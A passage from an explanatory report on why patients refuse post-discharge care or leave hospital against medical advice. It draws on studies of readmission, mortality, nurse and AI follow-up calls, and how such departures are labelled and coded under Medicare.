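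Staff at hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs report the same pattern. *They Have the Ability to Say Yes or No* (Hicks, Noel and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 314 staff at ten sites about why patients are readmitted. Forty-one of them named veterans' refusals and decisions as a cause. They were frustrated by patients who accepted a service and then refused it when it arrived. They also thought that veterans often overestimated how well they could look after themselves, and that refusal did the most harm to patients with no family support, poor cognition or no home. These are the views of staff, who see the patients who refuse care and return but rarely hear about those who refuse it and do well.

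*Better transitional care?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2012) describes a coaching programme at six Rhode Island hospitals. Just over half of the patients approached agreed to take part, but only a quarter of those completed the home visit, or 14% of everyone approached. Some phone numbers did not work, and some patients cancelled because they already had home health care and could not see what a coach would add.

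Patients chosen by a readmission model behave in much the same way. *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis* (Yende, Talisa and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Pittsburgh monitoring trial, which took only patients whom the insurer's or hospital group's model rated at moderate or high risk. During recruitment, 1,337 people declined and 1,573 consented, so about 46% of those who made a choice declined. Of the 887 consenting patients assigned to monitoring, 60% enrolled in it, and those who enrolled answered 56% of the questionnaires. At these rates, fewer than a third of the people asked would have used the monitoring at all.

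### Referrals that never become visits

A patient who is referred to home health care but never gets a visit may have refused it, or the agency may never have sent anyone. Li, Qi and Werner (2020), in *Assessment of Receipt of the First Home Health Care Visit*, followed nearly 2.4 million Medicare discharges with a home health referral in the 2016 financial year. Only 54.0% led to a visit within 14 days. In another 8.3%, the patient returned to hospital, entered another institution or died before a visit. In the remaining 37.7%, the patient received no home health care.

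Medicare's records do not show why these visits never took place. Li and colleagues suggest that agencies were short of staff or selective about patients, that patients changed their minds, or that discharge codes were wrong. They think coding errors explain few of the cases, since 93.2% of patients coded as going to a nursing facility did receive care in one. Patients who refused while still in the hospital are probably not in these figures, because a hospital would have little reason to code them as referred. If so, the missing visits are in addition to the refusals that hospitals know about.

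Limited supply probably explains a large share of the home health referrals that don't lead to a visit. Among patients who had joint replacements, *Bundled Payment Impacts Uptake of Prescribed Home Health Care* (2025) found that uptake in 2014–15 ranged from 51% in Rochester, New York, to 99% in Beaumont–Port Arthur, Texas. Patients' preferences are unlikely to differ enough between the two places to explain that gap. The number of home health workers also fell by nearly 12% between 2013 and 2019. Even so, around four in five joint-replacement patients with a referral got a visit in 2016–18, well above the rate for Medicare patients in general.

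In *Fewer Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries Are Receiving Recommended Home Health Care*, Steele-Adjognon, Kelley and Koenig (2024) report that the share of home health referrals followed by care fell from 66% in 2016 to 59% in 2022. Their 2016 figure is 12 points higher than Li and colleagues' figure for almost the same period, so the two analyses must count differently, and the decline is more reliable than the exact percentages. The decline began before the pandemic, and the number of active agencies had been falling since 2013, so the cause is unlikely to be mainly that patients became choosier.

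Li and colleagues found that 48.0% of Black patients and 46.1% of Hispanic patients received visits, compared with 55.3% of white patients. People poor enough to qualify for Medicaid as well as Medicare also received visits less often. Agencies may avoid neighbourhoods they regard as costly, and patients who have had bad experiences of medical care may be more likely to refuse a nurse's visit. About a third of home health aides report speaking a different language from their patients, so some apparent refusals could be due to a shortage of staff who speak the patient's language.

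*Unfulfilled Home Health Referrals Lead to Higher Mortality Among Medicare Advantage Members* (2024) looked at the recorded reasons patients went without home health care. Of 2,876 discharges of people in private Medicare plans, 761 were not followed by home health care within 30 days. Refusal was among the top reasons, as was failure to contact or find the patient. A hospital that counts every missing visit as a refusal will therefore blame patients for some failures by the hospital or its home health agencies.

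### The reasons patients give

Two Scandinavian trials recorded why patients refused. *The Importance of Risk and Subgroup Analysis of Nonparticipants* (Rosted, Poulsen and colleagues, 2016) covers a Danish trial for people aged 70 and over who went home within three days of arriving at an emergency department and were at raised risk according to a screening questionnaire. A nurse would assess each patient's problems and make a plan to solve them. Of 399 people invited, 128 (32%) refused. *Why patients decline participation in an intervention to reduce re-hospitalization* (Flink, Brandberg and Ekstedt, 2019) reports that 232 (60%) of 385 Swedish patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease declined to join a trial of self-care coaching.

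| Reason | Philadelphia and New York (139 refusers) | SWIFT (28) | Rosted and colleagues (128) | Flink and colleagues (212 with data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels well or sees no need | 34% | 43% | 4% | 16% |
| Already has enough help | 8% | Included above | Not coded | 17% |
| Too ill | Not coded | Not coded | 43% | 15% |
| No time for more illness-related activities | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded | 14% |
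| Not interested, or dislikes this kind of help | Not coded | 29% | 10% | 7% |
| Objects to the study or hoped for usual care | Not coded | 21% | Not coded | 11% |
| No reason obtained | 46% | 7% | 43% | 2% |

The figures in the bottom row depend more on the staff than on the patients. The Swedish researchers wrote down each answer as close to word for word as they could and had almost no blanks. In the other two large groups, nearly half the refusals have no explanation, and Rosted and colleagues suspect that their nurses did not press hard enough for one. The patients whose reasons are missing may have had different reasons from the rest.

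Feeling well is the most common reason for refusing care in the American studies. This may be sound judgement or just relief at going home. In SWIFT, 52% of those who opted out had a respiratory disease, compared with 28% of those who accepted the visits. The researchers suggest that these patients may have felt better after their hospital stay. A patient whose breathing has recovered can reasonably feel well and still be at risk of another attack.

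Patients who refuse care because they feel well often also have help from family. One Swedish patient, for example, had two children who were doctors. Other family arrangements are less reliable, and the Philadelphia and New York researchers advise staff to check with the relative, who may not have agreed to help or may be unable to.

Some patients refuse because they already have too much care. A seventh of the Swedish refusers said they had no time for more illness-related activities. One had so many appointments with a dietician, a physician and a nurse that the appointments had become a strain. A few were looking after someone else, including a woman whose husband had Alzheimer's disease and wanted no outside help. If the invented patient from the LACE example has a husband with dementia at home, she would be in much the same position, and a visitor might make her week harder.

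The most worrying reason for refusing is being too ill, which is easy to miss because people usually picture a refuser as someone who feels fine. Some of the Swedish patients got breathless just from talking on the phone. Rosted and colleagues point out that "too ill" can also mean that a patient already has daily carers and cannot face more. Flink and colleagues grouped illness, crises, lack of time and similar reasons as being unable to manage more tasks. That group (41.5%) was almost as large as the group who saw no need (42.5%).

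Some patients refuse care because they don't want strangers in their home. Patients in a heart failure programme at Baylor, a Texas hospital group, told staff "I don't want you coming into my house", according to Today's Hospitalist. United Hospital Fund's *Home Health Care Refusals* also describes a fear that a stranger will give orders or judge how the patient lives. Care providers interviewed for *Managing multiple chronic conditions in the community*, a Canadian study, said families feared that accepting services meant a move to long-term care was coming. Programme staff told Hung and Nicosia (2015, *Implementing a Transitional Care Program for Older Adults at High Risk*) that older patients had fixed ideas about what needing help at home meant, and that these ideas affected whether they enrolled.

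Published lists of reasons for refusal include cost and distrust, but none of the four counts has a category for either. Joint Commission's *Improving access to home care* lists co-payments under private insurance, privacy, seeing no need for the service and not knowing what it is. Three of the four counts come from trials, which presumably charged patients nothing, so those patients had little reason to cite cost. Distrust is even harder to count, because a patient who distrusts the hospital is unlikely to tell its nurse and may well be among those who gave no reason.

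### Phone calls from nurses and machines

Most patients who miss follow-up phone calls do so because they never pick up. In *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, Du, Anada and colleagues (2026) studied nurses' calls to patients in British Columbia two days after discharge. The patients were chosen partly by their LACE scores. Of the 3,911 people assigned a call, 1,752 (45%) completed it. Nurses could not reach the rest and left voicemails inviting them to call back. In 40% of the completed calls, nurses found at least one gap, such as a misunderstood instruction or missing follow-up.

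Hospitals now use artificial intelligence (AI) agents that hold spoken conversations, which makes such calls much cheaper to attempt. At hospitals in the American group UHS, about 40% of patients answer the AI agent's call and 30% complete it, according to Becker's Hospital Review (2026). Hippocratic AI, which sells such agents, gives similar figures. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports a campaign with a 45.6% connection rate and a 24.9% completion rate. In a call centre, under 3% refused to deal with the agent. If that holds elsewhere, few patients object to talking to a machine, and the main obstacle is the same one nurses face, that patients don't answer the phone.

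Other recent results fall in the same range, with one exception:

| Source | Method | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Nurse's call | 45% of patients completed it |
| Becker's Hospital Review | AI voice call | About 40% answered, 30% completed |
| *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* | Automated call with keypad answers | 44% of 6,867 patients answered all five questions |
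| *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care* | Text messages | 87% of 7,246 patients answered at least one |
| *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* | AI voice call | 49.5% of 5,498 attempts connected |
| *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* | AI voice call | 66.9% of 338 calls completed |

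The keypad and text figures come from separate studies summarised in *Automated Discharge Instructions in Medical and Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. Replying to one text is much easier than finishing a call, but in a smaller study in the same review, staff reached only 34% of patients by text and 55% by phone. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a 2026 trial, counts call attempts, and a patient who misses one call may answer the next.

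The highest completion rate for AI calls comes from *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, a 2025 trial of volunteers. Completion fell from 76% at the first contact to 47% at the seventh. Part of that drop may have occurred because the researchers replaced many of the later calls with a survey, which fewer people completed, rather than because patients tired of AI.

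UHS patients who complete the AI call have a readmission rate about 5% lower than those who do not, but this is poor evidence that the call works, because patients who are already back in hospital or too ill to talk cannot complete it. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing everyone assigned a call, whether or not they answered, with patients who were not assigned one. Emergency visits within 30 days were 12% lower (2% to 22%) in the group assigned a call, but there was no clear difference in readmissions (rate ratio 0.94, P = .54). The study was not a strictly randomised trial, because assignment depended partly on nurses' availability.

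### Does refusing care cause readmissions?

The Philadelphia and New York researchers took their results to suggest that post-acute care has a "powerful effect" in preventing readmission. On that view, patients who refuse care come back because no nurse was there to notice a swollen leg or a missed tablet. But they may also differ from patients who accept care in unmeasured ways, such as how carefully they take their medicines or how soon they call a doctor, and might have returned just as often even with a nurse.

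The first view has some support, since every measured difference in health favoured the patients who refused care. To undermine that view, unmeasured differences would have to favour the patients who accepted care and outweigh the measured ones. This is possible, as the researchers suggest that adherence, health literacy and engagement may matter as much as clinical risk.

The size of the odds ratio counts against the view that refusing care causes the extra readmissions. If refusing care multiplies the odds of readmission by 2.13, accepting it must cut them by more than half. Kaiser's programme, one of the more successful, was associated with a reduction of only 9%. Weeks of home nursing might do more than Kaiser's phone calls, but an effect several times as large would be surprising.

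The adjustment is also flawed because it included quality of life, problems and unmet needs that patients reported 7 to 14 days after discharge. By then acceptors had begun to receive care, and some patients in either group could already have been back in hospital. Adjusting for things that happen after the refusal can distort the comparison in either direction. The study shows that refusal was common and that looking healthy did not protect refusers from readmission, but it cannot show what would have happened if they had accepted.

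A Danish trial by Rosted and colleagues offers a clearer test, because the programme had no effect on the trial's main outcomes. Within six months, 61% of the people who refused to take part had returned to hospital, compared with 38% of participants, and 18% had died, compared with 8%. Refusing an ineffective programme can hardly have caused these differences, so the refusers must have been different to begin with, although their ages, diagnoses and screening scores looked the same. However, every participant, including those in the control group, had visits from geriatric nurses, and the trial could not show whether those visits helped.

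Patients' reasons for refusing distinguished their outcomes better than the screening score did. Among those who called themselves too ill, 27% were readmitted within a month and 24% died within six months. Of the 55 who gave no reason, 18% were readmitted within a month and 15% died within six months. None of the five who felt too healthy were readmitted in the first month, but three were by six months. Five people are too few to draw conclusions from, but the higher risk of death in the "too ill" group is hard to dismiss (odds ratio 3.50, interval 1.64 to 7.49).

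The private Medicare data show a different pattern again. After the groups were weighted to make them comparable, 10% of patients who never received home health care were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 13% of those who did. Over 180 days, the figures were 24% and 33%. But more of the patients without home health care died, 3% compared with 2% at 30 days and 14% compared with 11% at 180 days. A visiting nurse may spot a dangerous change and send the patient back to hospital, which would both raise readmissions and save lives.

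The deaths are weaker evidence that home health care helps than they appear, because the researchers counted patients as treated only if they had a visit within 30 days of discharge. Anyone who died before the first visit went into the untreated group, even if they had been willing to accept care. That would make home health care look protective even if it did nothing. The same rule should also have pushed early readmissions into the untreated group, but readmissions were still lower in that group, so that finding is more reliable. However, the untreated group includes both people who refused care and people whom no agency reached.

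Only a trial that randomises the offer of care can separate the effect of the care from the kind of person who accepts it. Yende and colleagues come closest to this for patients flagged by a model. Low uptake does not seem to explain why monitoring failed, because the estimates stayed similar when they looked only at patients who had enrolled, or compared patients likely and unlikely to engage. Readmissions rose among people aged 65 and over, with 90-day rates of 39% and 48% under the two kinds of monitoring and 30% under usual care, so older patients who declined the programme probably lost nothing by it.

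A doctor therefore has no good basis for telling the invented patient that refusing a home nurse will double her odds of coming back. Asking why she refuses would be more useful. If she feels well and her daughter lives next door, her refusal adds little reason for concern beyond her score. If she is too exhausted to have anyone in the house, her risk may be much higher than the predicted 17%, and her doctors should reassess her before she goes home.

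## Leaving hospital against medical advice

A patient who leaves hospital against medical advice refuses the rest of her treatment there, and often the follow-up staff would have arranged. Wang and Zhu's hypothetical patient would be doing this if she went home. Leaving against advice is far rarer than turning down a home visit, and easier to count because US hospitals give it its own discharge code.

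### How many patients leave, and who they are

*Medicare Enrollees Left Acute-Care Hospitals Against Medical Advice at Increasing Rates*, an August 2025 report from the US health department's inspector general, shows that 0.68% of Medicare patients' discharges were against medical advice in 2006 and 0.99% in 2019. The rate reached 1.17% during the COVID-19 pandemic and was back to 1% in 2023.

The number of departures rose by only 16% between 2006 and 2019, because Medicare patients had fewer hospital stays overall. Part of the rise in the rate may therefore come from a change in who gets admitted. If hospitals now treat more of the simple cases without admitting them, the patients they do admit may be more likely to leave. However, the rate rose in most of the medical categories the inspector general examined.

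| Medicare patients, 2019–2023 | Left against medical advice |
|---|---|
| Medicare only | 0.68% |
| Medicare and Medicaid | 2.15% |
| No mental health diagnosis | 0.72% |
| Mental health diagnosis | 1.51% |
| Hospital with five stars (highest rating) | 0.66% |
| Hospital with one star (lowest rating) | 1.95% |

Poverty seems to matter more than hospital quality. Patients poor enough to have Medicaid as well as Medicare left five-star hospitals against medical advice more often (1.58%) than patients with Medicare alone left one-star hospitals (1.27%). The hospital may matter too, since the rate in each group was two to three times as high at one-star hospitals as at five-star ones. These departures do not directly lower a hospital's rating for readmissions or deaths, because those measures exclude stays that end this way.

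Younger patients are more likely to leave against medical advice. *Association of Hospital Discharge Against Medical Advice With Readmission and In-Hospital Mortality* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2020) reports that 1.5% of adult admissions ended this way in a database representing nearly 20 million US admissions in 2014. Of the patients who left against advice, 43% were under 45, compared with 19% of the others. *How does discharge against medical advice affect risk of mortality* (Alagappan, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) reports a rate of 3% among 26,187 patients at a medical admissions unit in Edinburgh.

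The highest rates of leaving against medical advice come from particular places and illnesses. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Readmission Rates of Patients Discharged against Medical Advice*, report 16.1% at a Vancouver hospital that serves one of the poorest neighbourhoods in Canada. *A population-based analysis of leaving the hospital against medical advice* cites rates from 0.1% among women who have just given birth to 51% in an inpatient programme for anorexia. It also reports that having left before is the strongest known predictor of leaving. Among the Vancouver patients who returned within a year, 44% of those who had left against advice did so again on their first return, compared with 4% of those who had originally stayed.

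### How often they come back

Among Medicare patients who left against advice, 34.6% were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 16.2% of those discharged home. These rates are unadjusted, and the gap varies widely by illness. Patients who left during a stay for a bone, joint or muscle problem were more than four times as likely to return as those discharged home, while for some blood cancers and other tumours the difference was slight. Part of the fourfold gap may be due to the comparison group, which includes patients who had planned joint replacements, few of whom return.

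In Tan and colleagues' study, readmission rates were 21.0% after leaving against advice and 11.9% after other discharges. The odds ratio was 2.01 (95% confidence interval 1.97 to 2.05) after adjustment for age, sex, chronic illness, income, insurance and type of hospital. The Edinburgh patients, who pay nothing for hospital care, returned 1.9 times as often as expected (1.5 to 2.2). Both studies therefore found a rough doubling under different payment systems, but neither could adjust for how ill patients were when they left.

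In Tan and colleagues' data, 19% of readmissions among patients who had left against advice came within a day and 43% were to a different hospital, compared with 6% and 24% of other readmissions. A hospital that counts only its own readmissions will miss many of these patients, and the doctors who see them next may not have their records.

### Deaths inside and outside hospital

In the Medicare figures, patients who left against advice also died about twice as often, with 4.23% dying within 30 days compared with 2.09% of those discharged home. Tan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found an adjusted odds ratio for death of 0.80 (0.74 to 0.87), which would suggest that leaving protected patients.

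The main reason is that Tan and colleagues' database records only deaths in hospital. A man who leaves with untreated pneumonia and dies at home appears in it as a patient who was never readmitted. They think this hides more deaths among people who leave against advice than among other patients, because those who leave are more often homeless and have more trouble getting care.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of every 1,000 patients who leave against advice die within 30 days, compared with 20 of every 1,000 other patients. If a quarter of the deaths in the first group and 60% of those in the second happen in hospital, a database that records only hospital deaths will show 10 deaths per 1,000 for the first group and 12 for the second, making the group with twice as many deaths look slightly safer.

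The unadjusted death rates, 2.5% for patients who left against advice and 5.6% for the rest, appear to be shares of readmitted patients rather than of everyone discharged. If 5.6% of everyone discharged had died in hospital within 30 days, nearly half of the 11.9% who returned would have died there, which is implausible. If so, patients who leave against advice are more likely to return but less likely to die once readmitted. Applying both adjusted odds ratios to the other patients' rates suggests that even in-hospital deaths within 30 days would be more common after leaving, at about 1.0%, compared with 0.7% for similar patients who stayed.

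Tan and colleagues' paper is also the source Wang and Zhu's survey cites for its claim that leaving against advice has caused "higher hospital mortality". The paper reports the opposite. The claim may well be right about deaths in general, but it needs a different source.

A study by Allan Garland and colleagues covered 1.9 million admissions in the Canadian province of Manitoba and counted deaths wherever they happened. ECRI's *Leaving against Medical Advice Associated with Increased Mortality, Readmission* (2013) reports that patients who left against medical advice were two and a half times as likely to die within 90 days as other patients. Medical Xpress' *Patients leaving hospital against medical advice more likely to be readmitted* (2013) adds that the higher risk lasted at least six months. Choi and colleagues cite a much smaller difference among US veterans.

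| Study | Deaths counted | Patients who left, compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare (HHS OIG) | All, within 30 days | 4.23% against 2.09%, unadjusted |
| Manitoba (ECRI) | All, within 90 days | About 2.5 times as likely |
| US veterans (cited by Choi and colleagues) | All, within 60 days | Hazard ratio 1.11 (1.02 to 1.21) |
| Edinburgh (Alagappan and colleagues) | All, over four to nine years | Hazard ratio 0.97 (0.76 to 1.24) |
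| United States (Tan and colleagues) | In hospital, within 30 days | Odds ratio 0.80 (0.74 to 0.87) |
| Vancouver (Choi and colleagues) | In one hospital, within a year | 6.7% against 2.4%, unadjusted |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly deaths occur in two groups. The Edinburgh average of 0.97 combines very different results by age. Among patients under about 33, leaving was associated with a hazard ratio of 2.6 (1.2 to 5.8). For those over about 66, the paper gives an interaction term of 0.19, which has to be multiplied by 2.6. The implied hazard ratio is about 0.49, so older patients who left died at about half the rate of those who stayed. Alagappan and colleagues suggest that an older person who can walk out without help is probably fitter than one who can't. Only 0.5% of patients in that age group left.

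### Why patients leave

*Against Medical Advice Discharge* (Holmes, Cooley and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies of patients' reasons for leaving, one based on focus groups and the other on medical charts. Both found that poorly treated pain and problems with drug use were among the main reasons. Work, childcare, long waits, poor communication and the repeated examinations in teaching hospitals also came up. *Shifts in Demographics and Characteristics Among Patients Leaving Against Medical Advice* adds unwillingness to have a procedure, and *The Determinants of Against Medical Advice Hospital Discharges* adds housing and transport.

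A patient who depends on opioids can go into withdrawal within a day of admission, and leaving may be the quickest way to stop it. Holmes and colleagues cite studies in which treating nicotine or opioid withdrawal cut departures by 50% to 60%. If that is about right, many patients who leave during withdrawal would be willing to finish their treatment if the hospital relieved their symptoms.

Family duties can be just as pressing, as when a parent has nobody to collect the children. In *Why Do Patients Leave against Medical Advice?*, Albayati, Douedi and colleagues (2021) mention a patient whose pet at home needed care, which the hospital's social support could arrange.

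Money matters most where patients pay for their own care. Albayati and colleagues cite a study in which 40.6% of patients who left against medical advice lacked the money to stay. The figure probably comes from *Leaving Against Medical Advice From In-patients Departments* (Hasan, Samad and colleagues, 2019), a study of a hospital in Karachi, so it is a poor guide to the United States. Hospital bills cannot explain the departures in Edinburgh, though lost wages might explain some.

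Patients who leave against advice also report much worse treatment by staff. *The experiences of patients who leave hospital against medical advice* (Kemp, Steele and colleagues, 2025) compares telephone survey responses from 1,177 people who left hospitals in Alberta, Canada, against advice with those from 143,303 people whom doctors discharged home. Only 39.8% of those who left against advice gave the best rating for involvement in decisions about their care, compared with 69.0% of those discharged by doctors. Patients who left against advice gave lower ratings on all ten measures, by 21 to 29 percentage points.

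Those interviews were held up to six weeks after the patient went home, so leaving angry may have affected a patient's answers to every question. The survey also left out people admitted for mental health problems and people who did not speak English. Still, the ratings fit other accounts. Kemp and colleagues cite an Alberta study in which First Nations patients who left care early described racism and stereotyping, and Albayati and colleagues cite patients with addictions who left because staff looked down on them.

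Fear of being judged can keep patients from seeking care after they leave. Holmes and colleagues cite a study in which 25% of patients who still had symptoms after leaving did not seek follow-up care because they worried about what doctors would think of them. A hostile conversation as the patient leaves may therefore increase the danger staff are warning about.

### Whether leaving causes the harm

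Leaving may raise a patient's risk by cutting treatment short. Alternatively, patients who leave may already be at higher risk because they are sicker, homeless, addicted to drugs or without anyone to help them.

The timing of readmissions supports the first explanation. If unfinished treatment is the cause, the effect should be strongest at first and then fade. Choi and colleagues matched 328 patients who left the Vancouver hospital against advice to 328 who stayed, by age, sex and main reason for the stay. Within 14 days, 25.6% of those who left had returned with a related diagnosis, compared with 3.4% of those who stayed. The adjusted odds ratio fell from 12.0 (3.7 to 38.9) at 14 days to 3.9 (1.9 to 8.2) at 90 days. Tan and colleagues also found that readmissions for the same condition were almost three times as common after leaving against advice (9.1% versus 3.4%), a larger gap than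 for readmissions of all kinds, which fits the same explanation.

An early return does not always mean that the patient got worse. If a woman goes home to arrange childcare and comes back the next morning to resume treatment, her return counts as a readmission. Tan and colleagues put the hospital cost of readmissions after departures against medical advice at $822 million in 2014, but acknowledge that this overstates the financial effect because finishing the first stay would also have cost money.

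There is strong evidence that the patients who left differed from the start from those who stayed. In Vancouver, 32% of those who left were homless, compared with 11% of those who stayed, and they had a median of four other illnesses instead of two. Choi and colleagues adjusted for several of these differences in their analysis of readmissions, but not in their analysis of deaths. They also had no measure of how severe each patient's illness was.

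The Edinburgh data on deaths support the same conclusion. Among younger patients, the survival curves of those who left and those who stayed did not separate until two to five years after discharge. Deaths among those who left were more often due to drug use, mental illness or accidental injury. Treatment missed by leaving early, such as a course of antibiotics, is unlikely to explain an overdose years later.

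Leaving early probably causes some of the readmissions in the first two weeks, while the later deaths of young people probably have more to do with other circumstances in their lives. None of these studies shows how many early readmissions are caused by leaving, and it would be unethical to randomise sick people to leave in order to find out.

If the invented 74-year-old goes home on day five, her extra risk of readmission depends on what the next two days in hospital are for. Going home could be dangerous if it means missing intravenous antibiotics she needs, but she may lose very little if the doctors only want to keep an eye on her. Doubled odds of coming back would raise her risk from 17% to 29%. However, the doubling comes from comparing different people, most of them under 65 and many of whom leave after only a day or two, so it doesn't show how much leaving would raise her own risk.

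### Whether a high-risk flag makes patients leave

No published study appears to have tested whether flagging patients as high risk makes them more or less likely to leave against medical advice. The trials of readmission programmes provide little evidence on this. The Charlotte trial excluded patients who left against advice, and its 1,876 patients would have been too few anyway. A trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in such departures from 1% to 1.5%.

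Flagging patients as high-risk could raise the number of recorded discharges against medical advice without changing what any patient does. Suppose a patient's doctors would normally have let her go home on day five, but they recommend day seven because of her risk score. If she still leaves on day five, the hospital records a discharge against medical advice instead of an ordinary one.

A flag could also change her decision. If it leads to extra days in hospital, unpaid bills and worries at home have more time to build up. Staff who know her score may press her harder to stay, and she may feel that they have already decided for her. The low ratings for involvement in Alberta suggest that this could matter, though they can't show that pressure made anyone leave.

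On the other hand, a flag might lead staff to ask earlier what would make it hard for a patient to stay. Staff often have time to act. In a study that Holmes and colleagues cite, 75% of patients who left had warned staff beforehand. Holmes and colleagues also describe a woman of 45 with a serious skin disease and a history of alcohol abuse who wanted to leave because she was lonely, anxious and sleeping badly in a shared room. Psychiatrists treated her withdrawal and anxiety, pressed for a single room and visited daily. She stayed for three weeks, until her tests were complete and she could be treated as an outpatient.

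The statistical evidence for such early help is thin. In one small study that Holmes and colleagues cite, 1 of the 11 patients who saw a psychiatrist within a day of admission left against medical advice, compared with about half of those who saw one later. Patients may get a late consultation because they are already threatening to leave, which would make early consultations look more effective than they are.

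A readmission score is also a poor way to find the patients who need this help. LACE gives no points for addiction, homelessness or having left against advice before. Most programmes act on a high score only after discharge, so the score probably has little effect now on whether patients leave early. A hospital that shows staff the score during the stay, as Duke does, could test for an effect by comparing how often patients just above and just below its threshold leave against advice.

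### The dispute over the label

Holmes and colleagues note that leaving "against medical advice" has no formal definition, and that one physician may use the label where another would record a routine discharge. When the inspector general's staff asked Medicare officials for a standard, the officials could cite only clinical judgement.

The physician David Alfandre has influenced much of the debate. In his 2009 paper "I'm going home", he set out ways to prevent patients from leaving against medical advice. Choi and colleagues summarise these as dealing with substance abuse, recognising psychological factors and using motivational interviews, in which the clinician draws out the patient's own reasons for staying. In 2013 he and a colleague questioned the practice itself in "What is wrong with discharges against medical advice (and how to fix them)". Others have since called for hospitals to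 drop the label "against medical advice".

Supporters of the "against medical advice" label argue that it records the patient's choice and the clinicians' worry, and that it may discourage staff from treating a dangerous departure as routine. Opponents reply that a careful note can record all of this without a label that stays on the patient's record. Holmes and colleagues report that clinicians treat a previous departure as a "red flag", and suspect that bias affects who gets the label, though they say nobody has tested this. The Medicare data do not settle whether labelling is biased. When hospitals recorded that a treatment had not been carried out, 53% of patients with Medicaid had left against advice, compared with 26% of those without it. But patients with Medicaid leave about three times as often overall, so this twofold gap is not evidence of unfair labelling.

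Albayati and colleagues suggest that a patient who accepts admission enters an unwritten contract to stay until the treatment has achieved its goal, and that leaving early breaches it. The comparison to a contract is weak, because a patient with capacity can withdraw consent to treatment at any time. Albayati and colleagues themselves say that staff should respect the decision if they can't resolve the patient's reasons for leaving.

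*Confronting Patients' Refusal to Undergo Treatment* points out that respecting a choice also requires that it be informed and free. Doctors therefore have a duty to tell the patient what could go wrong, how likely it is and which symptoms mean she should return. What they tell her must be true, because a patient who stays because of a false warning about the bill has not made an informed choice. In one study that Holmes and colleagues cite, 69% of trainee doctors and 44% of senior ones wrongly believed that insurers refuse to pay for a stay that ends against advice, and they passed this on to patients. Medicare pays the hospital its full rate for such a stay, unless the patient transfers to another facility.

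Some doctors also refuse prescriptions or follow-up appointments to pressure the patient to stay, or because they think offering second-best treatment would condone leaving. In a survey cited by Holmes and colleagues, 38% of nurses, 22% of trainee doctors and 6% of senior doctors thought that people who leave against advice should lose the right to follow-up care. Withholding care is hard to defend once the patient has decided to go, because it cannot keep her in hospital and will probably make her less safe at home.

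Clinicians can instead offer whatever part of the treatment the patient will accept. Albayati and colleagues give the example of a patient with a skin infection who refuses admission after antibiotic tablets have failed. Intravenous antibiotics at home, with clear advice about when to return, may be worse than treatment in hospital but much better than no treatment.

Doctors may fear being sued if such a plan goes wrong, and some hope a signed form will protect them. Holmes and colleagues cite a review of four lawsuits. The doctor or hospital won all four because the patients' side could not prove negligence, and one judge called the form "contrary to public policy and a nullity". Albayati and colleagues cite another author who thinks a properly conducted process can give legal protection. The two views are compatible if the protection comes from a documented conversation about the risks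 and the signature adds little.

Holmes and colleagues would keep the label but use it less. Under their definition, the patient must ask to leave and have decision-making capacity, and the recommended tests, treatment or discharge planning must be unfinished. Finishing them outside hospital must also be unsafe or very unlikely to happen. The invented patient would meet the first two conditions if she could explain her choice. But if she could safely take her remaining medicine at home and see her own doctor on Friday, her departure would be a routine discharge two days early.

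### What staff do when a patient goes

Hospitals are better at getting patients who leave against medical advice to sign the form than at arranging their care. *Clinical Characteristics and Discharge Planning for Inpatients Leaving Against Medical Advice* (Havanur, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the charts of 690 such patients who left a Mayo Clinic hospital in Arizona between 2019 and 2024.

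| Recorded in the chart | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| Patient signed the form | 86% |
| Clinician talked with the patient before departure | 84% |
| Risks of leaving | 67% |
| Patient's reasons for leaving | 64% |
| Follow-up ordered | 53% |
| Assessment of decision-making capacity | 47% |
| Prescriptions for use at home | 44% |
| Discussion of other treatment options | 38% |
| Patient told that they could come back | 17% |

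The follow-up was often just a general instruction to see the patient's usual doctor. The low figure for capacity does not necessarily mean that doctors failed to consider it, because they may not write anything down when they see no reason to doubt a patient's capacity. Staff may also have told patients that they could return but not recorded it. The figures for prescriptions and follow-up are higher than those in two earlier studies that Holmes and colleagues cite, where 21% to 24% of charts recorded prescriptions and 26% to 31% recorded plans for follow-up.

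Of the Arizona patients, 34% returned to the same hospital within 30 days, after an average of eight days. Havanur and colleagues think most had probably got worse, because so few charts recorded an invitation to return. That does not follow, since patients can return without being invited. The study also had no comparison group. The patients' average score on LACE+, an extended version of LACE that the researchers calculated afterwards, was in the high-risk range, so many might have returned even after an ordinary discharge.

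Better care when patients leave against medical advice may not prevent many readmissions. Holmes and colleagues cite a study that found no relationship between what doctors did when these patients left and whether they came back. Prescriptions and a proper appointment are still worth providing, because a patient who leaves needs treatment. Medicare doesn't tell hospitals what follow-up to arrange. It expects them to record that the patient declined to take part in discharge planning and that staff tried to include her, which a hospital can do and still send her home without her tablets.

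## How payment rules change what a refusal counts as

When a patient refuses recommended care and goes home, the hospital chooses a code for how her stay ended. That code can determine whether a return within 30 days counts against the hospital under Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program (HRRP).

### How code 07 removes a stay from the count

Every hospital claim to Medicare carries a discharge code. Code 01 means the patient went home. HHS OIG's *Medicare Enrollees Leaving Hospitals Against Medical Advice* lists code 07 as "left against medical advice or discontinued care".

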